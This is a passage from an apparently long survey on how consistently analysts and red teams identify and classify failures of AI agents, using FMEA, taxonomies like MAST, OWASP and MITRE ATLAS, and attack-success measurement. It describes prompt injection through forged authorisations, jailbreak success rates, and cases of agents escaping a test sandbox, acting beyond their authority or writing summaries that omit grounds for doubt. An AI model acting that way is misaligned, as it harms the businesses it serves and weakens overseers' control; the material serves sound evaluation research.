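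| Model: obeys an instruction in the customer's message | Decision: the agent approves a claim that does not qualify |
| Model: misreads the order date | (same entry as above) |
| Model: invents an exception to the policy | (same entry as above) |
| Human approval: approves without reading the claim | None |
| None | Look-up: the agent opens another customer's order |
| None | Approval: the agent's summary leaves out the reason for doubt |
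| None | Payment: the agent closes the claim before the payment goes through |

If only the first four rows count as matches, the lists share 4 of 12 distinct entries, a Jaccard index of 33%. If the single decision entry may match all three entries about the model, the index is 5/9, or 56%. The lists are invented, so neither figure is evidence about real analysts, but the differences in content are typical of the two approaches. The component list has three separate things for the developer to fix in the model, which the workflow list merges into one. The workflow list has three entries about what passes between parts. For example, the agent may write a short but accurate summary, and the member of staff may make a sensible decision based on it. An analyst who asked only how each could fail alone would miss the problem in what passes between them.

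### What analysts cannot settle in advance

The reactor shutdown system had too many combinations of inputs to test them all, but its engineers knew which sensors it read. A customer can write anything to the refund agent, so analysts have to invent classes of input, such as honest but unclear messages or forged authorisations. Two teams that choose different classes will ask different questions about the same agent.

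It may also be unclear what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and they count a system as successful when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. By that standard, an agent that approves a valid claim for an invented reason has failed. An analyst who checks only whether the right customers were paid would not record this as a failure. Both positions are defensible, so the team has to choose one before it starts.

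Updates are a further difficulty because they can change the system between analyses. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a new model version can fundamentally change the behaviour of a multi-agent system. Two teams that analyse the same refund agent a month apart may therefore disagree because an update changed the agent in between.

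An AI system may fail differently on the same task even when it has not been updated. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed attempts at web tasks by three multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a job. They then reran each task three times from the beginning. The original failure recurred in 68% of the reruns, and only 41% of the failures recurred in all three. The results varied even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Two analysts who look for failure modes by trying out the same agent may therefore see different failures, even if both are careful. They can avoid this by working from the same recorded runs, but those runs will contain only some of the ways the agent can fail.

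Defects in how a system's parts fit together can also hide failures within the parts. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, 2026) built an artificial test of an early-stage AI system for financial audits. They planted errors in some of the documents and ran the system 220 times. Their monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because defects in how the system's stages fitted together masked the difference. One of those defects appeared in every run. An FMEA that went through the audit task by task could have listed the planted errors correctly and still missed the main problem. The test covered only one system, with known integration defects, so it is unclear how common such masking is in more mature systems.

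### How three recent schemes were built

The most direct adaptation of FMEA is the AI-FMEA that Pan and colleagues proposed in September 2026. It places failures at four levels, which for the refund agent might look like this:

- technical component: the model misreads the order date;
- operational loop: the agent keeps retrying a payment without checking whether the first attempt worked;
- agentic conduct: the agent issues a refund that it has no authority to issue;
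- network and governance: if the shop added a second agent to summarise claims for the first, a detail could get lost between them.

A table then lists 12 failure modes with their levels, typical causes, warning signs and controls. It has no severity, occurrence or detection scores, so it is closer to a set of prompts than to a finished FMEA.

The levels overlap by design. At least six of the 12 failure modes span more than one level, and Pan and colleagues say that a severe incident may involve all four. In their example, an agent in a cybersecurity test finds a way out to the internet (component), carries on past the intended limits (loop), affects real systems without authorisation (conduct) and exposes weak oversight of the test (governance). The overlap helps with diagnosis because it points to four different things to repair, but it makes worksheets harder to compare, since two analysts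 who each record a single level could choose different ones and both be right. Pan and colleagues present the scheme as a perspective on the field, based on earlier research and reported incidents, and do not report having separate analysts apply it to the same system.

Boston and colleagues use FMEA later, to sort what monitors detect in a running system. They assess severity, probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects and for how long). Exposure replaces the usual detection score, presumably because the monitors have already detected the failure. Fixed rules then assign each finding to one of four severity levels adapted from a US military safety standard. In the audit test, the rules left 10,210 findings to automated monitoring and sent 243 to people.

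The fixed rules always give the same severity to the same finding, which removes the inconsistency that Dalosto observed when people rescored the same failures. However, writing the rules takes judgement, and a second team might write different ones. Boston and colleagues did not ask a second team to write its own rules.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built the taxonomy in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* from recorded failures. They labelled 397 failures described in research papers, then merged or split the labels until they had a draft taxonomy. They tried the draft on 1,196 failures from GitHub, adding a type only when several reports showed a recurring mechanism that no existing type covered. The final taxonomy has 65 types of failure. They also labelled each GitHub failure with who or what was responsible, one of five workflow stages, and one of six capabilities, such as reasoning or carrying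 out actions. Because the scheme records both a stage and a capability, users don't have to choose between dividing the system by step and dividing it by function.

The mix of failures differed sharply between the two sources. Failures of an external tool or service made up 26% of the GitHub failures but only 3% of those from papers. Planning failures made up under 1% of the GitHub failures and 8% of those from papers. Li and colleagues warn that this may reflect what people tend to report in each source rather than how often each failure happens. Either way, the choice of source affects an FMEA, because a team that takes its prompts from research papers will spend more time on planning failures and less on broken connections than a team that takes them from bug reports.

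The responsibility label has three values. If a refund fails because the agent made up an order number, the agent is responsible. If the payment service was down, the cause is external. If the service returned a garbled reply and the agent did not check it, the failure may count as mixed. Only ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures (0.8%) were labelled mixed, which is surprisingly few given how often researchers describe interactions between parts as the main difficulty with agents. Bug reports may seldom contain enough detail to show an interaction, or annotators may tend to choose one side because the rules reserve "mixed" for cases where both sides clearly contributed or the evidence favours neither.

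### Finding failures and sorting them

An FMEA team has to find failures before it can classify them, but nearly all the agreement figures for AI systems are for classification. Annotators receive a record of a run already known to have failed and choose a label for it. This is probably easier than finding failures, as it was in the STRIDE study.

*MASIF* (2026) provides one small result on how consistently people find failures. It used a language model to mark failures that occurred during runs of multi-agent systems, and two people then independently audited 45 runs for failures the model had missed. Together they found 21 more, but both found only five of these. That is a Jaccard index of 24%, close to the 20% for the two hospital groups. The overlap on a complete list might be higher, because the failures the model missed were probably harder to notice than most. On the other hand, the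 auditors had finished records to read, which an FMEA team often lacks.

Failures of AI agents are often hard to notice, even afterwards. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, 75% of failures produced no error signal. The system returned a plausible answer that proved unusable when someone inspected it. An annotator who receives a run already marked "failed" does not have to detect the failure.

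Li and colleagues' annotators also did not have to decide how many failures a report contained, so they could not disagree about it. Of the 467 bug reports and code changes in the study, 301 described several failures. Before anyone assigned labels, a language model split each report into steps with one fault each, and a person checked the boundaries. When Shebl compared the hospital worksheets, the number of failures was one of the main things she had to decide.

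### Agreement before and after the categories are refined

Li and colleagues are unusually open about the low agreement in their pilot. Cohen's kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because people interpreted the detailed types and the boundaries between stages differently. The researchers rewrote the definitions and boundary rules. A second annotator with 14 years' experience in computer science then practised on separate examples and labelled a new sample without seeing the earlier labels.

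| Label | Kappa, 150 failures from GitHub | Kappa, 80 failures from papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Workflow stage | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The gain probably came mostly from the better rules. Agreement on the 65 types was about as good as agreement on the five stages, which is encouraging because the sorting of interface problems had become much less consistent at the most detailed level. But these figures come after refinement and practice, with an annotator the research team had prepared. An FMEA team that downloads the taxonomy and starts work would be working in conditions closer to the pilot's. No outside team seems to have repeated the exercise, which is unsurprising because the paper dates only from October 2026.

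The best-known agreement figure in this field is much higher, a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. MAST has 14 failure modes, including repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early. They fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. The study covered more than 200 tasks on seven multi-agent frameworks and involved six expert annotators. Kappa reached 0.88 after repeated rounds of checking agreement and revising the taxonomy. This shows that experts can come to share a set of definitions, but not that someone who had only read the definitions would apply them in the same way.

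Luan and colleagues provide the closest thing to an outside test of MAST. They condensed it into four broader categories and had three people with software engineering backgrounds practice on examples, then independently label all 536 failures in their study. Fleiss' kappa for the main category was 0.62. The drop from 0.88 is notable because four categories would normally produce better agreement than 14. However, the categories, systems and instructions all differed, so this isn't a failed replication. A fourth person then reviewed every case and could overrule the others. In 21% of cases, the final set of categories differed from the first three people's combined labels.

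*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), by another team, used a language model to sort more than 1,600 failed runs into the 14 original modes and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it can't be compared with the kappas. The paper's comparison of different agent systems also shows a limit of the taxonomy, since several modes can occur only if agents communicate with each other.

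That limit matters for the refund agent because it doesn't work with other agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted MAST for single agents that operate a computer, keeping some modes, removing some and reinterpreting others. For instance, it split "step repetition" into two categories, one for an agent that fails to change its plan and one for an agent that ignores feedback. Two people could therefore both say they had used a version of MAST, even though one recorded a single failure mode where the other had to choose between two.

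Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of their own material MAST covers. When they compared the two sets of categories, 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. They then judged 50 of the failures individually and found that 39 did not fit MAST, compared with 33 under the category comparison. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 (kappa about 0.32). It is therefore hard to tell how far even two published taxonomies overlap. NRC had similar difficulty when it tried to match eleven sets of failure modes for digital systems.

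### Causes, failure modes and blame

*ATBench* (2026), a collection of recorded agent runs for testing safety, separates the source of the risk, the failure mode, and the real-world harm, which correspond roughly to the cause, failure mode, and effect columns of an FMEA. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety independently labelled 50 unsafe runs, and the researchers compared the students' labels with the benchmark's final labels.

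| | Source of the risk | Failure mode | Real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 82% | 70% | 88% |
| Annotator 2 | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| Annotator 3 | 86% | 72% | 86% |

All three students did worst on the failure mode, which fits the trouble that analysts have with that column elsewhere. The percentages do not correct for chance, and people agree less easily when they have more categories to choose from, so part of the gap may come from how finely *ATBench* divides each column. The figures also measure how often each student matched an official answer, not how often the students matched each other.

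Other studies have people identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts do this using logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, and the team settled the final labels by consensus. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators did a similar task. Before they conferred, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed their labels and agreed unanimously on all of them, as the procedure required. A dataset's final labels can therefore look much more certain than the annotators' initial judgements.

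Annotators seem to agree more when they learn a rule for tracing a failure back to its origin. *CUADebug* (2026) briefed six researchers on the difference between the final symptom and the earliest mistake that led to it, then had them label failures of agents that operate a computer. Before resolving their differences, they chose exactly the same step in 85.8% of cases and the same broadest category in 94.6%. Luan and colleagues, who also asked for the earliest point where intervention was possible, found that all three annotators chose the same point in 74% of cases and at least two did in 96%. *CUADebug* had no comparison group without the briefing, and its failures may have been simpler because annotators did not have to assign blame between agents.

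A rule of this kind also decides some cases by convention. Suppose the refund agent retrieves an outdated policy, the model repeats it as current, and an employee approves the refund. Under Li and colleagues' rule, annotators choose the stage where the defect entered, if the evidence shows it, and otherwise the first point where it became visible. Annotators who follow the rule will look first at the retrieval step and so agree more often, but their agreement does not show that retrieval is the best place to intervene. The shop might do better to show the policy's date to the person who approves the refund.

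Agreement seems to depend a good deal on whether a failure leaves concrete evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out research projects and found that failures were easier to agree on when they left such evidence, for example a code file that contradicts the report. The researchers have less confidence in their labels for the depth of an agent's thinking and its ability to adapt. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents working together had properly grounded what they told each other, rather than stating or assuming things without confirmation, and their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.398. In an FMEA, "pays the refund twice" is therefore likely to be more reproducible than "reasons poorly about the claim", although the second may cause the first.

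Kappa can be misleading. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) had AI agents reproduce results from social science papers and asked annotators to classify each divergence from the original results. The annotators agreed on the type of divergence in 96% of cases, but kappa was zero. This can happen when almost every item belongs to one category. If one annotator puts everything in that category and another does so for all but 4% of the items, the agreement expected by chance is also 96%, so kappa is zero. The annotators agreed on the source of the error in only 48% of cases, largely because one of them chose "unsure" more often. The audit covered only four papers, but it shows why readers need to see the raw agreement and the spread of categories as well as kappa.

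Low agreement can have different causes that need different remedies. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors, where annotators don't follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions don't determine the answer, and impossibility, where the data don't contain the answer. Better definitions can reduce ambiguity, as probably happened between Li and colleagues' pilot and their final sample, but they can't help with impossibility. If the refund agent's log doesn't record which version of the policy it retrieved, an annotator can't tell whether the documents or the model caused the failure, however the categories are worded. A team that carries out an FMEA before the agent has run has no log, so it has to rely on the design and its own expectations of the model's behavior.

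## Taxonomies in red-teaming

A team that analyses an AI agent before release has no record of how the agent fails, but it can try to create one by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully. Like FMEA, red-teaming produces a list of problems. Red teams often use a taxonomy of harms or attacks to plan the search and to report how much they covered. Two teams can cover every category of the same taxonomy and still find mostly different problems, so full coverage does not show that their findings agree.

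Red-teaming is loosely defined. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and research and concluded that significant questions remained about what the term means and what role the practice can play in regulation.

### From categories to findings

Two teams testing the same chatbot could both use the 12 hazard categories in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists four categories of crime: violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex-related crime and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight categories are hate, defamation, sexual content, privacy, intellectual property, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, and specialised advice (on elections, finance, health or law).

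Each team has to turn these categories into a test plan. For the category of specialised advice, one team might ask about doses of medicine and another about tax returns, so both plans would cover the category but have no test in common. A plan may also include requests that don't belong in it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten prompts on political activities that other researchers had written to test whether language models break their providers' usage policies. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and clearly be allowed for two.

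Testers differ in skill, persistence and language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of prompts in English but only 1% in Yoruba, and three of the six models refused no Yoruba prompts. Two teams using the same categories could therefore get very different responses if one tested in English and the other in Yoruba. These figures don't measure how often the models gave harmful responses, because a model that doesn't refuse may have misunderstood the prompt.

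Next, somebody decides which attempts succeeded, and the team sorts the successes back into the categories. A finding may end up in a different category from the test that produced it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two automated classifiers flagged the story for violence, while two other judges dismissed it as parody. A test planned under misinformation would therefore produce a finding about violence or no finding, depending on the judge.

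Suppose two teams have each tested all 12 categories and found 30 problems, and six problems are on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 30 − 6 = 54 distinct problems, so the Jaccard index of their findings is 6/54, or 11%. If the developer fixes only the problems on one team's list, 24 of the other team's 30 will remain. A summary that gave only the number of findings per category might show no difference between the teams. The capture-recapture formula would put the total at 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 problems, so the small overlap doesn't mean that either team did badly. But an auditor who knows only that a team covered every category can infer very little about how many problems are left.

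The 11% also depends on which findings count as the same, as with the hospital groups. In red-teaming, many differently worded requests can expose the same weakness, and one team may count it once while another counts it many times.

### How four taxonomies divide the problem

The MLCommons categories describe harmful content in a model's answer. MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, describes what attackers do. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* distinguishes the tactics in ATLAS, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, from the techniques, which are the methods for reaching them.

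OWASP, an open-source security community, publishes two lists of ten risks. The current edition of its list for applications built on language models came out in August (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, the list begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency. The other seven risks are weaknesses in the supply chain, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context (such as instructions that users aren't meant to see), flaws in how a system stores and searches documents, and improper handling of the model's output. The list for agents begins with goal hijacking and tool misuse (OWASP, 2025).

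The list for language models mixes items that belong in different columns of an FMEA worksheet. Prompt injection is usually a cause, and misinformation is closer to an effect. Excessive agency, meaning that a system has more permissions or autonomy than it needs, is a design weakness that makes other failures worse. The list still works as a reminder of what to protect against, but one incident can easily fit several entries. The table shows one plausible way to sort three failures of the refund agent.

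| What the refund agent does | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP, language models | OWASP, agents | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays out because of a forged authorisation in a message | Prompt injection | Prompt injection or excessive agency | Goal hijacking or tool misuse | None, because the harm is in the payment and not the reply |
| Insults a customer's religion | None, unless an attacker provoked it | No obvious category | No obvious category | Hate |
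| Pays twice after a timeout | None, because there is no attacker | No obvious category | Tool misuse, at a stretch | None |

The double payment has no obvious place in any of the four taxonomies, although a shop might well care about it most. ATLAS and OWASP are mainly about security, and the MLCommons benchmark tests general chat systems, so the omission isn't a defect. But a team that took its test plan from one of them would have no reminder to look for double payments. The military checklist for FMEA includes "failure to stop", which would have reminded the team to look.

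OWASP maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, according to SC Media. The mapping helps readers find related entries, but two teams that start from different taxonomies can't use it alone to translate their results. The refund agent's forged authorisation could go under either of two entries on each OWASP list, and the mapping doesn't show which one a team chose.

The edition of a taxonomy can also change what a team tests. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories of the previous one but reordered eight and renamed one, with excessive agency moving up to third. A team that tests only the top three would therefore have a different plan this year. ATLAS changes faster. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics and 66 techniques for the September 2025 version, and Vectra AI counts 16 and 84 two months later. *MITRE ATLAS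 Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that one recent project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

A coverage figure therefore goes out of date quickly. The red-teaming company Gray Swan's *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (February 2026) claims direct coverage of 13 of 14 tactics, or 93%, but ATLAS already had 16 tactics by then. If MITRE had only added tactics and the company covered none of the new ones, the figure would have been 81%. The map also shows coverage of six of the 14 techniques for attacking agents that MITRE added in October 2025, or 43%. These figures describe what the company's products can test, not how many weaknesses they would find.

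### Whether judges agree that an attempt succeeded

Two teams could make the same attacks and still report different findings if they disagree about which ones worked. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) provides an early measurement of this disagreement. People attacked several versions of a language model and rated their own success, and reviewers then rated a random sample of 500 attacks on each of two versions. Agreement was "poor to fair" by Fleiss' kappa, which usually means a value of no more than about 0.4. According to the paper, self-ratings are subjective and can vary with the kind of attack and the tester's background.

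Agreement was much higher in the study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, where Cohen's kappa between annotators ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, with no systematic drop from English to the other languages. Agreement was perfect on refusals, partly because software flagged them before people checked them. But annotators also disagreed about harmful content in only 2.5% to 4.7% of cases. The researchers credit clear guidelines. The questions may also have been easier, since a model's answer usually shows plainly whether it refused, while the reviewers in 2022 had to rate how successful each attack was on a scale.

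Most red-teaming research doesn't rely on people to judge whether a model's output is harmful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that 39 used a safety classifier, 35 used a language model as judge, and 13 used human annotators (some papers combined methods). Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. Most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

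Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same responses to see how much the choice of judge matters. They used 520 harmful requests from a standard dataset and two published attack methods on two fairly small language models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For the weaker attack, one researcher also labelled all 1,040 responses under a guideline fixed in advance and counted 48 successes. The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of these responses, unanimously accepted ten, and disagreed on the other 112. The table compares four of the judges with the human labels. Its last column treats successes as findings and gives the Jaccard index between each judge's list and the human list.

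| Judge | Responses counted as successes | Human-labelled successes missed | Successes not on the human list | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 7 | 27 | 55% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 3 | 20 | 66% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 35 | 45 | 14% |

OpenAI's tool agreed with the human on 92% of the responses, but the two identified few of the same attacks as successful. Raw agreement is misleading here because nearly all the attacks failed, and kappa was only 0.21. A language model given explicit criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer agreed most closely with the human, with a kappa of 0.81.

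Some of the disagreement came from plain errors, such as when OpenAI's tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from different definitions of success. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what a request asked and producing output that could cause harm. A search for refusal phrases tests only whether the model declined, so it counts an obviously joking fake news story as a success. The human guideline counted a response to a fake news request only if it could plausibly cause harm. For weapons or hacking requests, it counted any response that gave steps, even if they would not work.

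The differences were large enough that two papers could draw opposite conclusions from the same outputs about which model was safer. Human labels gave similar success rates for Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's tool gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. Changing the threshold also changed the success rate. With one judge's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or higher gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

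Under all eight judges, the stronger attack was far more successful than the weaker one, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The human labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues do not treat them as ground truth. They note that an annotator with programming experience can tell whether code would work but may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country.

### When attack success rates can be compared

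Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that this usually means the share of goals the testers achieved, where each goal is one harmful request. A tester can try the same request many times, so this can differ from the share of attacks that succeed. They argue that two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

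Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure on the first condition is a published comparison of two attack methods on one language model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the 89% rate, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the best-scoring one was harmful. For the other method, they used a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to measuring survival after two years for patients on one treatment and three years for patients on another.

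Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. An earlier study had reported that 31% of 160 unaltered requests succeeded on a Llama 2 model at the first try, and that the best of its 17 attack methods reached 88%. When they generated 50 responses to each unaltered request and counted it as a success if any response succeeded, the rate was 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack may come from the number of tries.

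The second condition fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. The rate that testers should expect to observe is:

observed rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge detects 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, while on the second it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference. The same gap can appear when two red teams test one system with different judges that are equally accurate overall.

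MLCommons meets more of these conditions than most red-teaming exercises. Its benchmark gives every system in the official test 12,000 private prompts per language, uses the same set of evaluation models throughout, and grades each system against a reference system. A grade of "good" means the system gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference. This makes the results much easier to compare, though the evaluation models may still make more mistakes on some systems than on others. The tradeoff is a narrow scope, since the current version covers only single exchanges and excludes hazards such as bias that require longer or repeated interactions.

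### Government institutes that tested the same agents

Joint exercises by government institutes come closer to having separate teams examine the same AI system. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported a pilot test of one model. The network's second exercise covered testing in different languages, and its third covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which had participants from nine governments and public bodies, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the European Commission and the United Kingdom.

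In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two agents attempted 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in material the agent would read, and some were innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. The exercise measured how well judges agreed about an agent's behaviour. It didn't measure whether the institutes would have found the same problems independently, because they shared the tasks and the annotation guide, and Singapore ran the main tests.

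Two language models and human annotators each judged whether the agent had passed. One model's verdict differed from the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A common disagreement was over agents that began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification. Humans failed these agents for partial compliance, while some model judges passed them because they had not finished the task.

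The humans also disagreed with each other. One annotator might see harm in a run where another saw none, and some marked difficult cases "not applicable" while others insisted on a pass or fail. The tasks caused part of the disagreement, because the institutes had to ask, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions before testing starts, much as FMEA standards call for analysts to record their ground rules.

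In another part of the exercise, on cybersecurity, the British, European and Australian teams ran two agents ten times on each task in two sets of security puzzles. These tests measure an agent's capability, not its safety, but they show how much results can vary between runs. In one set of 79 puzzles, the first agent solved 45 (57%) in some attempts but not others, and the second did so for 39 (49%). If the first agent's chance of solving each of those 45 puzzles was between 10% and 90%, two teams that each ran it once would expect opposite results on about 10% to 28% of the whole set, even if neither made a mistake.

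The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else the teams varied. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Two agents and two puzzle sets are too few to generalise from safely, but the result suggests that red teams who want comparable figures should agree on the tasks before the details of the set-up.

### Whether a taxonomy helps or narrows the search

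Supporters of taxonomies argue that without one, nobody can tell what a red team looked for. *STAR* (2024) goes further by generating each tester's instructions from a set of parameters, so that the organisers can direct attention to particular risks. It claims that this gives them better control over the search at no additional cost. *STAR* also matches testers and annotators to the subject by expertise and demographic group, and adds an arbitration step that uses the annotators' reasoning when they disagree. If two teams worked from the same generated instructions, their test plans would differ less, but their attempts and judgements could still differ, so more control over the search need not make their findings overlap much more.

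*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team used a common scheme for modelling threats across more than 100 AI products, covering both safety and security. The team also aimed to go beyond standard benchmarks by imitating real attacks on complete systems. This suggests that one scheme can serve many products and still leave room for open-ended testing. But the paper is one company's account of its own work, and a red team without the scheme might have found as much.

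The opposing worry is that people stop looking for whatever the taxonomy leaves out. Wan and colleagues' experiment provides direct evidence of this problem for judges. OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no category for misinformation, missed 35 successful attacks, and 23 of them were responses to requests for misinformation. Comparing studies won't reveal a gap they share. Wan and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 papers they reviewed reused an existing taxonomy and only four proposed a new one.

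The evidence about testers is less direct. The rapid growth of ATLAS shows that any given edition lacks techniques that MITRE will later add, but not that testers who used an older edition failed to try them. For the latest revision of its list, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with a large collection of real incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) puts the number of incidents at 7,714. OWASP writes that "the vote and the data parted ways in specific, useful places". Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, whom OWASP (2026) quotes, says that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. So even hundreds of experts can misjudge which risks matter most in practice, although incident records also have gaps.

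Both sides may be right, because red teams have different purposes. A buyer comparing two chatbots needs fixed categories, tasks and judges, while a developer trying to find out what could go wrong needs testers who follow up anything odd. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction by excluding from their criticism any red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible. One confirmed example is enough for that, and a success rate would add little. It is a mistake to use the result of one kind of exercise for the other, for instance by treating 12 covered categories as evidence that few problems remain.

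A detailed taxonomy also does not guarantee that testers will find the problems it names. The student teams used the STRIDE catalogue on a software system and still missed threats that it covers.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how a taxonomy affects the reproducibility and breadth of red-teaming. Several teams would test the same unchanging AI system for the same number of hours, half with a taxonomy and half without, and one panel would judge all the attempts. The teams with the taxonomy should have more findings in common if it makes results more reproducible, and should report fewer problems outside its categories if it narrows the search. Red teams can already collect some of this information by spending part of their time testing without the taxonomy and separately counting findings that fit none of its categories.

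## Language models as FMEA analysts

Experiments with several separate teams are expensive, which may be one reason why so few exist for FMEA. A language model can produce another list in minutes, so it is easy to measure how well its lists agree. However, most measurements so far come from methods related to FMEA, mainly STPA and the hazard analysis that carmakers carry out.

### From a system description to a worksheet

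In early experiments in 2023, a human analyst asked ChatGPT questions and used the answers to look for possible causes of hazards. The simplest way to get a whole FMEA is to paste a description of the refund agent into a chat and ask how it could fail. Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* warns that free-form prompts often produce output that is inconsistently structured and hard to trace back to the inputs. Developers therefore tend to split the work into steps.

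The analyst first gives the model a description of the system. *From Documents to Database* (2025) demonstrates an application that drafts FMEAs from reference documents. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026), the model starts by extracting components and signals from architecture diagrams. In *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, Renu (2025) gave a chatbot public data on vehicle recalls.

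The prompt then tells the model which columns to fill in, often with a few completed rows as examples, and may also contain a checklist. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes an STPA of a machine-learning system in which the model considered whether each control action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The paper reports that models were effective at working through this list.

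The analyst may run the model several times and combine the results. An application that Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues built at IBM does this (*Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment*). A person or another program then has to remove duplicates, which raises the same matching problem as comparing two teams' lists. Finally, experts review the rows. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated as much of an automotive hazard analysis as they could and still considered expert review crucial.

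Each step involves settings that can change the list, including the model and its version, the temperature, the seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices, if the provider supports it), the wording of the prompt, the examples and the documents. A prompt that mentions fraud will probably produce more rows about forged authorisations, and a model without the refund policy can't identify an ambiguity in it. Providers can also change a model without notice, so a team that wants to repeat its analysis needs to record more than the model's name.

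### Four models and a radiotherapy workflow

The most detailed test of language models in FMEA itself comes from radiotherapy planning. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could add failure modes that experts had missed in the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based system that outlines tumours and organs on a patient's scan and then plans the treatment. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of the system. They found 68 failure modes in the first, which covered one kind of treatment for cervical cancer, and 290 in the second, which covered the wider workflow.

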